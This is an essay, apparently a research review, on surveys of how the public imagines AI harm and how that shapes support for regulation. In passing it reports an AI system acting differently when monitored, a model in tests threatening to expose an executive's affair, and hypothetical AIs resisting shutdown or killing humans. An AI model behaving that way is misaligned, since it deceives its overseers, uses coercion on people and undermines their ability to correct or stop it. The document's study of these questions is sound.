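But the same description also mentions that one person might use a superintelligence to control the world, which is misuse, and that nobody knows how to control such a system perfectly. People gave a single rating for the whole description, so we can't tell from its thirteenth place whether the money-making machine did not worry them or whether they found superintelligence too remote to worry about.

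Suppose a woman firmly believes that companies will tell powerful AI systems to maximise profit, and that the systems will hurt people along the way out of indifference rather than ill will. She would probably give the German statement about uncontrollable AI a high rating. In the 2023 British poll, she might well choose "trying to take over or destroy", because controlling the economy would help profits. Public First would then count her together with people who expect a robot revolt.

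A year later, the same respondent would hesitate. The machines she imagines don't seek to destroy anything, so she could truthfully answer that this was unlikely, and the poll would count her among the people who think a superintelligence would be harmless. In Quinnipiac's poll, she could choose autonomous agents, or she could blame the executives and choose humans. Her unchanged opinion would raise the figure for hostile AI in one poll and lower it in another.

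We can't tell from these surveys how many people are like her, but the German averages give a hint. Respondents leaned towards expecting AI that humans can't control and that makes independent decisions about people's lives. They leaned against expecting it to consider humans a threat, and even more strongly against expecting it to act according to moral concepts (−32.1). Together, these answers look like a description of a machine that is powerful and amoral but not hostile, which is roughly indifference.

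The hint is weak because different people rated different statements, so perhaps hardly anyone held all four views. A machine without morals could also be faulty, or simply a tool. The combination does show that when few people expect AI to be hostile, it need not mean that they expect it to be good.

The gap may exist partly because indifference takes longer to explain than the alternatives. "AI will turn against us" is five words, while an explanation of the money-making machine has to include a goal, a method and a reason to resist being stopped. But Zhang and Dafoe described something close to it in one sentence, and a pollster could write, "An AI harms many people because they are in the way of a task it was given, not because it wants to hurt them."

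The item would be most useful in a matched set. Researchers could randomly give each respondent one of the five versions of a single event, such as the poisoned waterworks, keeping the number of victims and the time frame the same. Any difference in how likely people found the story would then come from the motive. About 390 people per version would give a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two versions, so the experiment would need roughly 2,000 people, a common size for national polls.

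### Why the figures don't form a ranking

The table collects the main items, with the motives that each could include.

| Survey | What the item describes | Category | Result | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauner and colleagues, Germany | AI "is misused by criminals" | Misuse | 67.7 | Average expectancy, −100 to +100 |
| Brauner and colleagues | AI "can no longer be controlled by humans" | Loss of control, any motive | 18.1 | Average expectancy, −100 to +100 |
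| Brauner and colleagues | AI "considers humans as a threat" | Closest to rebellion | −11.6 | Average expectancy, −100 to +100 |
| Public First, UK, 2023 | AI tries to take over or destroy civilisation | Malice, rebellion or indifference | 29% | Share who chose it as an important risk |
| Public First, UK, 2023 | A chatbot claims to be conscious and asks to be freed | Closest to rebellion, without harm | Most surprising | Rank among the events offered |
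| Public First, UK, 2024 | A superintelligence actively seeks to destroy civilisation | Closest to malice | 38% | Share who thought it likely if someone built one |
| AIMS, US | Creators keep control of their AI | Loss of control, any motive | 27% | Share who trusted them to do so |
| Zhang and Dafoe, US, 2018 | AI does harm while doing its programmed job | Indifference or accident | 60% | Average estimated chance in the US |
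| Zhang and Dafoe, US, 2018 | AI fails in the military or infrastructure | Accident | 55% | Average estimated chance in the US |
| Travis M., US, 2025 | A superintelligence pursues its goal at humanity's expense | Indifference, misuse or loss of control | 13th of 16 | Rank by average concern |

The results column runs from accidents at the top to malice and then loss of control, but this order doesn't show which people fear most, because the figures measure different things. The 55% for critical systems failures is the average probability respondents gave, while the 38% for a destructive superintelligence is a share of respondents. Only about 37% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents thought it more than 60% likely that critical failures would affect large numbers of Americans, so by that measure accident would be about level with malice.

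The time frames also differ. German and American respondents considered the next ten years, while British respondents in 2024 considered a machine that somebody might build within thirty years. A person who expects AI to become hostile in 2050 would therefore count as a sceptic in the German survey but not in the British one.

Comparisons within one survey are much safer, provided the items describe harm on a similar scale. By that standard, the German statements about control and threat are the most useful pair in the table. Neither mentions deaths, both cover the same ten years, and respondents clearly expected one more than the other.

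## Whether people think a machine needs feelings or a will to be dangerous

The Germans in that survey rated statements that researchers had written. When people dismiss the danger of AI in their own words, some say what a machine would need before it could do harm, such as emotions, consciousness or a will of its own. Psychologists call it mind attribution when someone credits a machine with any of these.

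How to read any poll on fear of AI depends on whether people think a machine needs a mind to be dangerous. If most people think it does, those who fear AI probably picture malice or rebellion. If people can also fear a machine that they think feels nothing, they may well have indifference or accident in mind.

### Why some Americans dismissed the risk of extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers a survey from the same year, in which 1,101 US adults from Prolific read the statement, said whether they agreed and briefly explained why. Of these, 31.2% disagreed. Two researchers coded the 342 answers from people who disagreed,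 and could give one answer several codes.

| Reason for disagreeing | % of those who disagreed | % of the whole sample (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0 | 11.2 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 | 7.3 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 | 6.7 |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9 | 0.9 |
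| AI has no body | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The researchers did not weight the sample, so these aren't estimates for the whole country. Rethink Priorities estimated from an earlier survey that 26% of Americans disagreed.

Most of the reasons have nothing to do with a machine's mind. The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war probably prompted many of the answers about other priorities, including one that AI was "not nuclear war bad".

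The "not capable" answers are the most relevant to feelings. One respondent thought AIs were unlikely to "have a reason to take over because they don't experience actual emotion". Another didn't think AI could be conscious, and a third respondent thought it was nowhere near "free-thinking enough to be dangerous".

Only about 17 of the 1,101 respondents (5.0% of 31.2%, or about 1.6%) gave an answer of this kind. Fewer mentioned feelings, because the code also covers people who thought AI wasn't intelligent or independent enough. But other codes include some doubts about motive. For example, a respondent who didn't understand "why AI would want us to be extinct" was counted under "AI has no body" because they mentioned that too.

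Some respondents who wrote about control made a similar point about the will. One wrote, "It will only do as programed". Together, the codes for control and capability cover at most 13.8% of those who disagreed, or about 4% of the sample, including people who simply expected good regulation.

Because the question was open-ended, these low figures don't measure how many people think a dangerous machine needs a mind. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons and may make up a plausible one when asked.

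The biggest gap is that nobody coded the comments of people who agreed with the statement. Someone who wrote that robots will come to resent us would agree with the sceptics that danger requires feelings, but would expect machines to have them. Coding those comments might not have helped much, though, since many just repeated that AI was a risk.

### From no feelings to no danger

The respondent who wrote about emotion gave an argument with a missing step. In full, it would go like this:

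1. An AI will take over or harm people only if it has a reason to.
2. Only something with feelings can have a reason.
3. AI has no feelings.
4. So AI won't take over or harm people.

The respondent did not state the second step, as people often don't when a premise is about what a word means. Koçak and colleagues analysed the arguments of podcast guests and found that they left about 40% of their definitions unstated, compared with 9% of their claims about current facts.

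Whether the second step is true depends on what counts as a reason. If a reason means a felt desire, such as spite or ambition, the step is plausible, and the argument is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to hate us. But a satnav may keep sending lorries down a quiet street because that route is two minutes faster, and this is a reason even though the satnav has no feelings about the residents.

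In the waterworks example, the argument answers the fear of malice well, since a system that feels nothing can't enjoy or crave the townspeople's suffering. It answers only part of the fear of rebellion. An unfeeling machine wouldn't resent the engineers who planned to replace it, but it might still stop them if it had to stay in charge to finish its work.

The argument fails for the other three motives. The council gave the cost-cutting system its goal, and the system needed no feelings to pursue it. The system with the broken sensor had no reason to make anyone ill, so the argument's first step is false for accidents. That step is also false for misuse, where the former employee had the grudge and the machine only had to follow instructions.

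The version about programming has the same weakness, because the cost-cutting system did exactly what the council told it to do.

The two respondents may be less mistaken than this suggests, because neither claimed that AI could never hurt anyone. The one who mentioned emotion wrote only about AI taking over, and the one who called AI insufficiently free-thinking added that some safeguards were necessary against "humans using it fraudulently". Both could worry about accidents or misuse without contradicting themselves.

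Some researchers reject any link between feeling and danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a completely unconscious system could be a risk if it can tell when people are monitoring it and change its behaviour accordingly. On this view, safety depends on what a system can do and whether it can plan, so nobody needs to settle whether it has experiences.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) defends a more careful version of the sceptics' idea. It argues that AI would be safer if people could prove that it wasn't conscious and the AI itself had good grounds to believe this. Unlike an AI that knew it felt nothing, one that considered itself conscious might conclude that its own welfare mattered more than everyone else's, and that morality required it to favour AIs, even if that meant killing all humans.

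The machine in that scenario kills deliberately, but because it thinks this is right, not out of hatred or a wish for freedom, so its motive is closest to indifference. The paper also accepts that alignment problems would remain without consciousness, and that people could still use AI in very dangerous ways. It therefore supports the claim that a machine with less feeling would be less dangerous, but not the much stronger claim that a machine without feelings would be safe.

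### What Americans think feelings would change

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults on Prolific in May 2024, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. They told respondents that an AI with subjective experience would have its own inner perspective, from which it perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure or pain.

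Of the 383 people who saw the statement, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, 14% disagreed, 20% were neutral and 7% didn't know. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

"More dangerous" is a comparison, so the 59% may include people who think both kinds of AI are dangerous, as well as people who think unfeeling AI is harmless. The statement also doesn't specify a motive. A feeling machine might seem more dangerous because it could hate us, because it would want to protect itself from pain, or because people would feel too sorry for it to switch it off.

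Many people also see a benefit in AI having feelings. In the same survey, 38% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be able to behave more morally towards humanity, and 24% disagreed. Some respondents apparently thought that a machine able to suffer might understand why causing suffering is wrong.

People may also see feelings as a source of ability. Dreksler and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience.

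| Task | % of the public who thought it requires subjective experience |
|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68 |
| Act as a fair judge | 61 |
| Write a complex book | 56 |
| Run a political campaign | 33 |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31 |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20 |

Most people thought feelings were necessary for tasks that call for empathy or judgement, but not for making money or running a campaign, which would be much more useful in a takeover. So when people say feelings would make AI more dangerous, they are probably thinking more about what it would want than about what it could do. This is a guess, since the survey didn't ask them to explain.

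The survey's forecasts also show why the sceptics' argument may not reassure people for long. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed in 2024, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. Someone could accept the whole argument today and still worry about the future, because its third step might stop being true.

### An assistant that sets its own goals

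Feelings and a will are easy to confuse, and a survey question about one may make people think of the other. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in four experiments with 2,702 US adults from Prolific, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They call the capacity to sense and feel "sentience" and the capacity to govern oneself "autonomy". Three of the four researchers work at the Sentience Institute, which also runs the AIMS survey.

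Researchers first ran three pilot studies with 374 people to find out what the public means by "autonomy" and "sentience". Participants associated autonomy with independence, making one's own choices and changing one's goals. They associated sentience mainly with emotions, pain and pleasure, but counted free will as part of both.

In the experiments, participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and summarises information. The researchers randomly assigned each person one version of the description. They illustrated the versions with the example of a cool breeze lowering the temperature of a room.

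- The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze came, decided to give up its calculations, and read about wind and heat instead.
- The Corion without autonomy could never turn itself on, and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation.
- The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and was happy for the rest of the day.
- The Corion without sentience felt nothing.

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so some people read about a Corion with feelings but no autonomy, and others read about the reverse.

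Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate three statements about harm, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". They rated another three about bans, including a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The figures for the third and fourth experiments were converted from the test statistics in the paper.

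| Experiment | People | What varied | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | +0.28 | No clear effect |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | +0.11 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | No clear effect | No clear effect |

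Autonomy raised perceived harm every time it was tested, whether or not Corion had feelings. Sentience raised it only in the second experiment, where participants read nothing about Corion's independence. Autonomy never clearly changed support for bans, while sentience raised it once, lowered it once and had no clear effect in the largest experiment.

The second experiment probably differs because its text didn't say whether the machine had a will, and people seem to have assumed that a machine with feelings would have one. Those who read about the sentient Corion rated its autonomy 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read about the unfeeling one. When the later texts ruled out this assumption, feelings no longer made AI seem more harmful.

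Pauketat and colleagues also favour this explanation, though they mention others. ChatGPT had been released by the third experiment, and the change in news coverage could have affected the answers. The third experiment also labelled the two capacities explicitly, which might have confused people who think of them as one thing. The fourth experiment removed the labels, and feelings still had no clear effect on perceived harm.

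This might also explain why some of the 59% told Dreksler and colleagues that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous. The definition they read covered perceiving and feeling but didn't rule out a will, and many of them may have assumed that an AI with feelings would also have a will. If so, Americans are less worried about a machine having feelings than about it acting on its own will.

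The effects of autonomy are small, however. In the first experiment, the difference was about half a point on the seven-point scale. In the fourth and largest experiment, a randomly chosen person who had read about an autonomous Corion would rate AI as more harmful than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time. With no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50%.

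Autonomy influenced perceived harm more reliably than sentience did. Sentience changed reactions more on average, as the paper's abstract says, but that average covers all the outcomes, including how much of a mind people saw in Corion and whether they thought AIs deserved moral consideration. Sentience had a large effect on how much of a mind people saw.

The effects may be small partly because participants rated how much mind Corion had, but rated the harmfulness of robots and AIs in general. Someone could find Corion, an imaginary office assistant, alarming without changing their opinion of other AIs.

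The story in the first two experiments also gave Corion a reasonable motive for a small rebellion, which is odd for a study of threat. All participants read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped for the day. This can't explain the differences between groups by itself, since every group read it. But a Corion with feelings has more to resent than one without, which may have contributed to the effect of sentience in the second experiment.

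### Whether humanlike language makes AI seem more threatening

Far more people read that chatbots "think", "decide" or "understand" than read stories about Corion. Critics worry that this language makes readers see a mind where there is none. If people also fear machines with minds, the language might make them more afraid of losing control of AI.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this between January and May 2026. They used Prolific to recruit US participants without a background in computer science, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions.

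The main texts were about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). The researchers wrote two versions of each text, one with more humanlike language than the other. They changed the verbs and presented the software either as acting or as a tool that people use. For example, they wrote in the more humanlike version that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

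Hou and colleagues measured worry about losing control by asking how much people agreed with statements about AI such as "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". They measured blame by describing cases in which somebody used AI and harm followed, then asking participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility.

Humanlike language made no clear difference to answers to the control questions or to how much people blamed the AI. For both, the Bayes factor was about seven, meaning the answers were about seven times as likely if the language had no effect as if it had a meaningful one. The researchers count a factor above three as moderate evidence and one above ten as strong, so this is moderate evidence of no effect.

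The result for control is weaker than it looks because it combines two technologies. For recommendation systems, the evidence for no effect was moderate. For language models, it was inconclusive, with a factor of only 1.9, and the difference between the two versions was in the direction critics would expect. Few people fear being unable to switch off a recommendation system, however journalists describe it, so the evidence is less clear for the technology people are more likely to fear.

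In the blame questions, participants held the user most responsible on average, then the developer, and the AI least. Every case involved a mistake or human misuse, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies or somebody using AI to run a disinformation campaign. No case involved an AI with an aim of its own, so the ranking doesn't show whom people would blame if such an AI escaped and attacked a hospital.

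Of the 815 participants, 97 instead read texts about the dangers of AI, including an account of tests in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Afterwards, these readers had a clearly more negative opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers conclude that a text's subject may matter more than whether its language is humanlike.

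Answers to the control questions also give some support for this, although the researchers found no clear change between the danger group's answers before and after reading. The statements they used after the reading were more extreme. It's easier to agree that people may rely too much on AI than that nobody will be able to turn it off, so agreement fell in every group. Comparing the groups with each other is therefore more useful than comparing answers before and after.

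| What people read | Average change in agreement that humans may lose control |
|---|---|
| Dangers of AI | −0.14 |
| Language models, humanlike wording | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral wording | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | −0.69 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | −0.75 |

Agreement fell least among people who had read about dangers and most among people who had read about recommendation systems. The gap between the two technologies was several times larger than the gap between the two styles of writing.

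The danger texts may also have made people more likely to see a mind in AI. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and the researchers counted the humanlike expressions in their descriptions. The count rose among those who had read about dangers. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive on their own scale. If the effect is real, surveys could find a link between fearing AI and seeing a mind in it because fear leads people to see a mind, as well as because seeing a mind makes them afraid.

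### What the experiments leave out

The autonomy experiments come closest to showing that people can fear a machine without thinking it has feelings, but they don't show what people expect the machine to do, or why. The autonomous Corion isn't hostile. Its only independent act is to read about the weather, but it still made AI in general seem slightly more harmful.

Participants who read about the autonomous Corion could give AI the same harmfulness rating for different reasons, and the researchers could not tell those reasons apart from the rating alone. Suppose three participants each choose six out of seven. One might imagine Corion's successors rebelling against long hours by locking their boss out of the building. Another might imagine them as indifferent, too absorbed in reading to respond to a fire alarm. A third might think that a machine that turns itself on at random sounds faulty.

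The loss-of-control questions in the language experiment don't separate these motives either. But people were instructed to consider only the AI's behaviour, not the intentions of its developers or operators, so they were less likely to have misuse in mind than respondents to most surveys.

Both studies also measured opinions within a single session, so they cannot show whether years of reading articles that describe chatbots as "thinking" gradually change how people imagine AI. Such a change could occur even if reading one article has no effect. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

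Researchers could fill the main gap by adding a question to the end of the Corion story: "Suppose an assistant like this harmed someone. What would be the most likely reason?" Participants could choose between a wish to hurt the person, a wish to be free, a task that mattered more to it, a fault, and an order from someone else. If autonomy mainly increased the share who chose freedom, people would seem to think that a machine with a will might rebel. If it mainly increased the share who chose the task, they would be closer to expecting the machine to be indifferent to people.

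If many people who had read that Corion feels nothing still chose a wish to hurt someone as its motive, that would show that they don't think malice requires feelings, and the sceptics' argument wouldn't persuade them.

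## Whether the imagined motive affects support for regulation

A voter who expects machines to revolt might want to stop companies from building them, while a voter who worries about fraudsters might prefer stricter checks on who can use AI. The two might also support the same law for different reasons.

Cave and colleagues, who ran the Cambridge survey, expect the public's picture of AI to influence how governments regulate it. They worry that people who imagine killer robots will overlook problems such as biased algorithms. On this argument, voters who fear a robot revolt will demand protection from it, and lawmakers will neglect the software that rejects people's loan applications.

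The rival view is that people support AI rules in general, whatever danger they picture. Someone who fears the Terminator and someone who fears a faulty medical program would both vote for safety tests.

### What misdirection and blanket support predict

Suppose the town with the poisoned waterworks is considering five new rules. Some would help no matter what caused the disaster, and others would help only if it had a particular cause.

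| Rule | Versions of the disaster it would probably help with |
|---|---|
| A ban on AI running the water supply | Malice, rebellion, indifference and accident |
| Independent safety tests before use | Indifference and accident, and also malice and rebellion if the system doesn't hide them |
| Making the council compensate victims | Indifference, accident and misuse, because the council would choose its goals, sensors and passwords more carefully |
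| Strict checks on who can log in | Misuse |
| An off switch the system can't block | All five, once somebody notices the low dose |

A resident could sensibly support the off switch with any of the five motives in mind, so a poll on off switches would reveal little about which motive respondents have in mind. A poll on the ban or the login checks would reveal more, because the ban would do little to stop a former employee who can sabotage ordinary pumps, and login checks would do nothing to stop a machine with plans of its own.

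If imagining an AI revolt misdirects regulation, people who expect malice or rebellion should favour bans more than other people do, and care less about rules against everyday harms such as bias and fraud. The argument depends on the second prediction, because a voter who wants to ban superintelligence and also inspect loan software has not overlooked everyday harms.

If people give regulation blanket support, they should back general rules at similar rates whatever motive they imagine, and their support should depend on how worried they are. Both views could be partly right, since people might agree that AI needs rules but disagree about which ones, depending on the danger they picture.

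### Support for rules in late 2026

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Ninety-one percent said guardrails for AI systems were important, including 74% who called them very important. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. A CBS News poll published 12 days earlier also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

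*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation.

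The phrase "under human control" doesn't specify a motive, but the result for workers is still useful. If about 80% of adults gave high importance to each goal, at least 60% must have given it to both. For most Americans, then, worries about control haven't displaced a more ordinary concern for workers. This is only modest evidence against misdirection, because respondents could call every goal important without choosing between them, while a legislature has limited time.

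The two kinds of worry can coexist. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver the reporters interviewed, brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. But his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Rutgers University found in July 2026 that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Majorities of both Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) supported strict regulation, even though the parties had switched positions on whether they trusted AI to act in the public interest. People with quite different views of AI can evidently agree that it needs strict rules.

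### What a total of 86% can hide

These totals don't show whether people who fear AI itself want more regulation than people who fear its users. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents, leaving 15% who chose neither.

Among 100 people who answered in exactly those proportions, 86 would support independent safety standards and 14 would oppose them or have no opinion. The gap in support between the two groups depends on how those 14 people are divided between them.

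| The 14 who don't support standards | Support among the 52 who fear users more | Support among the 33 who fear agents more | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear users more | 38 of 52 (73%) | 33 of 33 (100%) | 27 points higher among those who fear agents |
| Spread evenly | 86% | 86% | None |
| All fear agents more | 52 of 52 (100%) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 42 points higher among those who fear users |

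The possible gap is larger in the last row because 14 people make up a bigger share of 33 than of 52.

Both extremes are unlikely, but smaller gaps in either direction are possible. For instance, support could be 92% among people who fear agents and 82% among people who fear users, or the reverse.

Even in the worst case for each group, 73% of those who fear users more and 58% of those who fear agents more support the standards. Blanket support is therefore correct at least in the sense that majorities of both groups want this rule.

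The totals show almost nothing about whether the imagined motive affects support for stricter measures. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. That 30% could consist entirely of people who feared agents more than users, in which case it would include 91% of everyone with that fear, or entirely of people who feared users more, in which case it would include 58% of them.

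Quinnipiac asked the same people both questions, so a cross-tabulation would show the actual gap instead of these limits. A sample the size of its March poll would contain about 730 people who fear users more and 460 who fear agents more. The difference between the two groups' support for safety standards would have a margin of error of about 5 points, allowing for weighting, so a 10-point gap would be clearly detectable.

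The 2023 British poll by Public First comes closer to answering the question. It found that 62% of adults supported a new government agency to regulate AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines. Most people supported the agency regardless of their views on the risk of extinction from AI or their familiarity with science fiction. This suggests that films about robot revolts were not the main reason people wanted a regulator, since support would then have been much lower among those who knew little science fiction.

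But support can differ greatly between groups even when there is "a majority in every group". About 21% of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI within a hundred years at 10% or more. If all of them had wanted the agency, support among everyone else would have been 52%, which is still a majority but 48 points lower.

### How worry and support for rules go together

CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) covers a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,500 US adults from March 2026. People who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want to restrict AI. This shows that a specific worry can go with support for restrictions, although a machine can put people out of work without any motive.

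Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, measured the link between perceived risk and support for policy more precisely, using 1,099 US adults' answers to the 2023 AIMS survey. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs might harm them personally, people in the USA and future generations. They also rated statements about slowing AI development and about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

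Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in governments, companies and AI. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing down and 0.59 higher on support for bans. On the seven-point scales, people who scored about 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored roughly one point higher on support for bans, which is a strong link for an opinion survey.

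Support for bans rises with worry, as it would if support were blanket, but the survey had no question about why an AI would do harm. The ratings of the three bans offer a small clue. If people thought AI would be dangerous mainly because of its feelings, they should have been much keener to ban sentient AI than very intelligent AI. Support averaged 4.82 for a ban on sentient AI, 4.66 for one on AI smarter than humans and 4.64 for one on data centres. The differences are tiny, and people can also oppose sentient AI because they don't want machines to suffer.

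Some of the link between perceived risk and support for bans may come from people who agree with almost any statement. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements meant seeing a danger, and agreeing with any of the three ban statements meant supporting a ban, so habitual agreement would raise both scores. The slowdown scale, which included one reverse-worded statement, had a weaker link with perceived risk. That fits this explanation, though people may also see a ban as the natural response to a serious danger.

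The link also doesn't show that worry causes support for bans. Someone who dislikes technology companies might support a ban for that reason, and then call AI dangerous because it suits the argument. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal rules in Europe depended largely on whether people thought existing EU policy was adequate. Two people with the same fear could therefore disagree about new laws because only one thinks the current ones are adequate.

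*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) distinguished between kinds of worry. It used answers from 7,855 people in ten European countries who took a November 2019 Eurobarometer, a regular survey with randomly selected respondents. The table lists the three concerns it examined.

| Concern about AI | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| It is unclear who is responsible, for example after an accident with a self-driving car | 50% |
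| AI discriminates by age, gender, race or nationality | 44% |
| There is nobody to complain to when something goes wrong | 39% |

In the same survey, 58% thought ethical AI required public policy intervention, and 18% thought the industry could handle the issues itself. Worry about having nobody to complain to was associated only with support for government regulation, while worry about unclear responsibility could be associated with support for government regulation, industry self-regulation or both.

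The kind of danger people have in mind can therefore be related to who they think should make the rules. But all three concerns are about unfair or unaccountable systems, and none involves a machine that wants something. Wilczek and colleagues write that one of these worries "exclusively drives" support for government regulation, which is too strong a claim for a survey that measured both at the same time. The data also predate ChatGPT by three years.

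### Experiments that change what people worry about

To test whether a particular worry makes people want regulation, researchers need to change that worry and hold everything else constant. Bullock and colleagues describe an experiment by Heinrich and Witko that came close to doing this. Presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. The experiment is better evidence of causation than the CBS cross-tabulation, and it suggests that the same message can affect some people's policy views and not others'.

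An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi provides more direct evidence about misdirection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, reports that narratives about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophes but not less concerned about current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants seem to have added a new worry without giving up their old ones. This result is the strongest evidence so far against misdirection, the idea that frightening stories make the public forget about everyday problems.

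The result doesn't refute every version of the argument, though. According to the review, institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention could still shift. A parliament could, for example, spend a session on superintelligence even if voters care as much as before about biased hiring software. The result is also about people's worries, and someone can remain worried about bias without wanting a law against it.

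An existential-risk narrative doesn't have to involve a revolt by AI, so changing how much people hear about extinction is different from changing the motive they attribute to AI.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and replies that people can care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about how they are connected. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop one of the subjects entirely, but it is weaker against someone who thinks regulators have the staff to deal with only one.

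*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and these distract people from the harm AI does today. The paper replies that the investment may have come first, with ChatGPT attracting interest and money and the faster development of AI then making people more concerned about existential risk. Even if the talk did attract investment, proponents of the argument would still have to show that the investment distracted people from current harms.

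Those objections are persuasive about what companies and investors do, but Cave and colleagues are worried about what the public imagines. Their worry could be justified even if talk of extinction never attracted an investor.

The closest thing to an experiment on motive and policy is the series about Corion, the imaginary office assistant, in which autonomy made AI seem more harmful but never clearly changed support for bans. Autonomy may still affect policy views, because the largest experiment raised perceived harm by only 0.11 standard deviations. Even if perceived risk raised support for bans at the full rate Bullock and colleagues found, support would have risen by about 0.06, which is too little to detect reliably with 1,451 people.

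### Films, labels and a ban on killer robots

Films may influence how people view autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about these weapons, wonders whether people would fear them if science fiction had not "primed us with visions of killer robots".

Young and Carpenter ran a survey experiment to test whether science fiction affects the argument over banning these weapons. They explain in Good Authority, a political science site, that campaigners for a treaty against the weapons call them "killer robots" and use images from popular culture, and that journalists have copied them. Young and Carpenter found that people's science fiction viewing predicted their attitudes to robots.

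A link between viewing habits and these attitudes doesn't show that films cause the attitudes, because people who already find armed machines disturbing may seek out films about them or avoid them. It also doesn't show which films matter or how. *The Terminator*, for example, shows a rebellious machine but also a lot of violence, and a viewer could come away fearing war in general.

Researchers can more easily randomize the wording of a survey than the films respondents watched as children. Carpenter reports that people were as likely to support a ban campaign when a survey called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as when the survey described it as a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concludes that people fear killer robots because the machines are frightening, not because of the name.

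The result suggests that campaigners aren't creating the opposition by using the name "killer robots". But it doesn't rule out that images of revolt influence people's answers. "Fully autonomous weapons" may bring the Terminator to mind just as quickly as "killer robots" does. If so, both groups pictured the same thing and would be expected to answer alike.

Public support for autonomous weapons seems to depend more on their perceived purpose than on their name. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. People can apparently become more willing to accept a frightening machine without hearing anything new about why it might turn dangerous.

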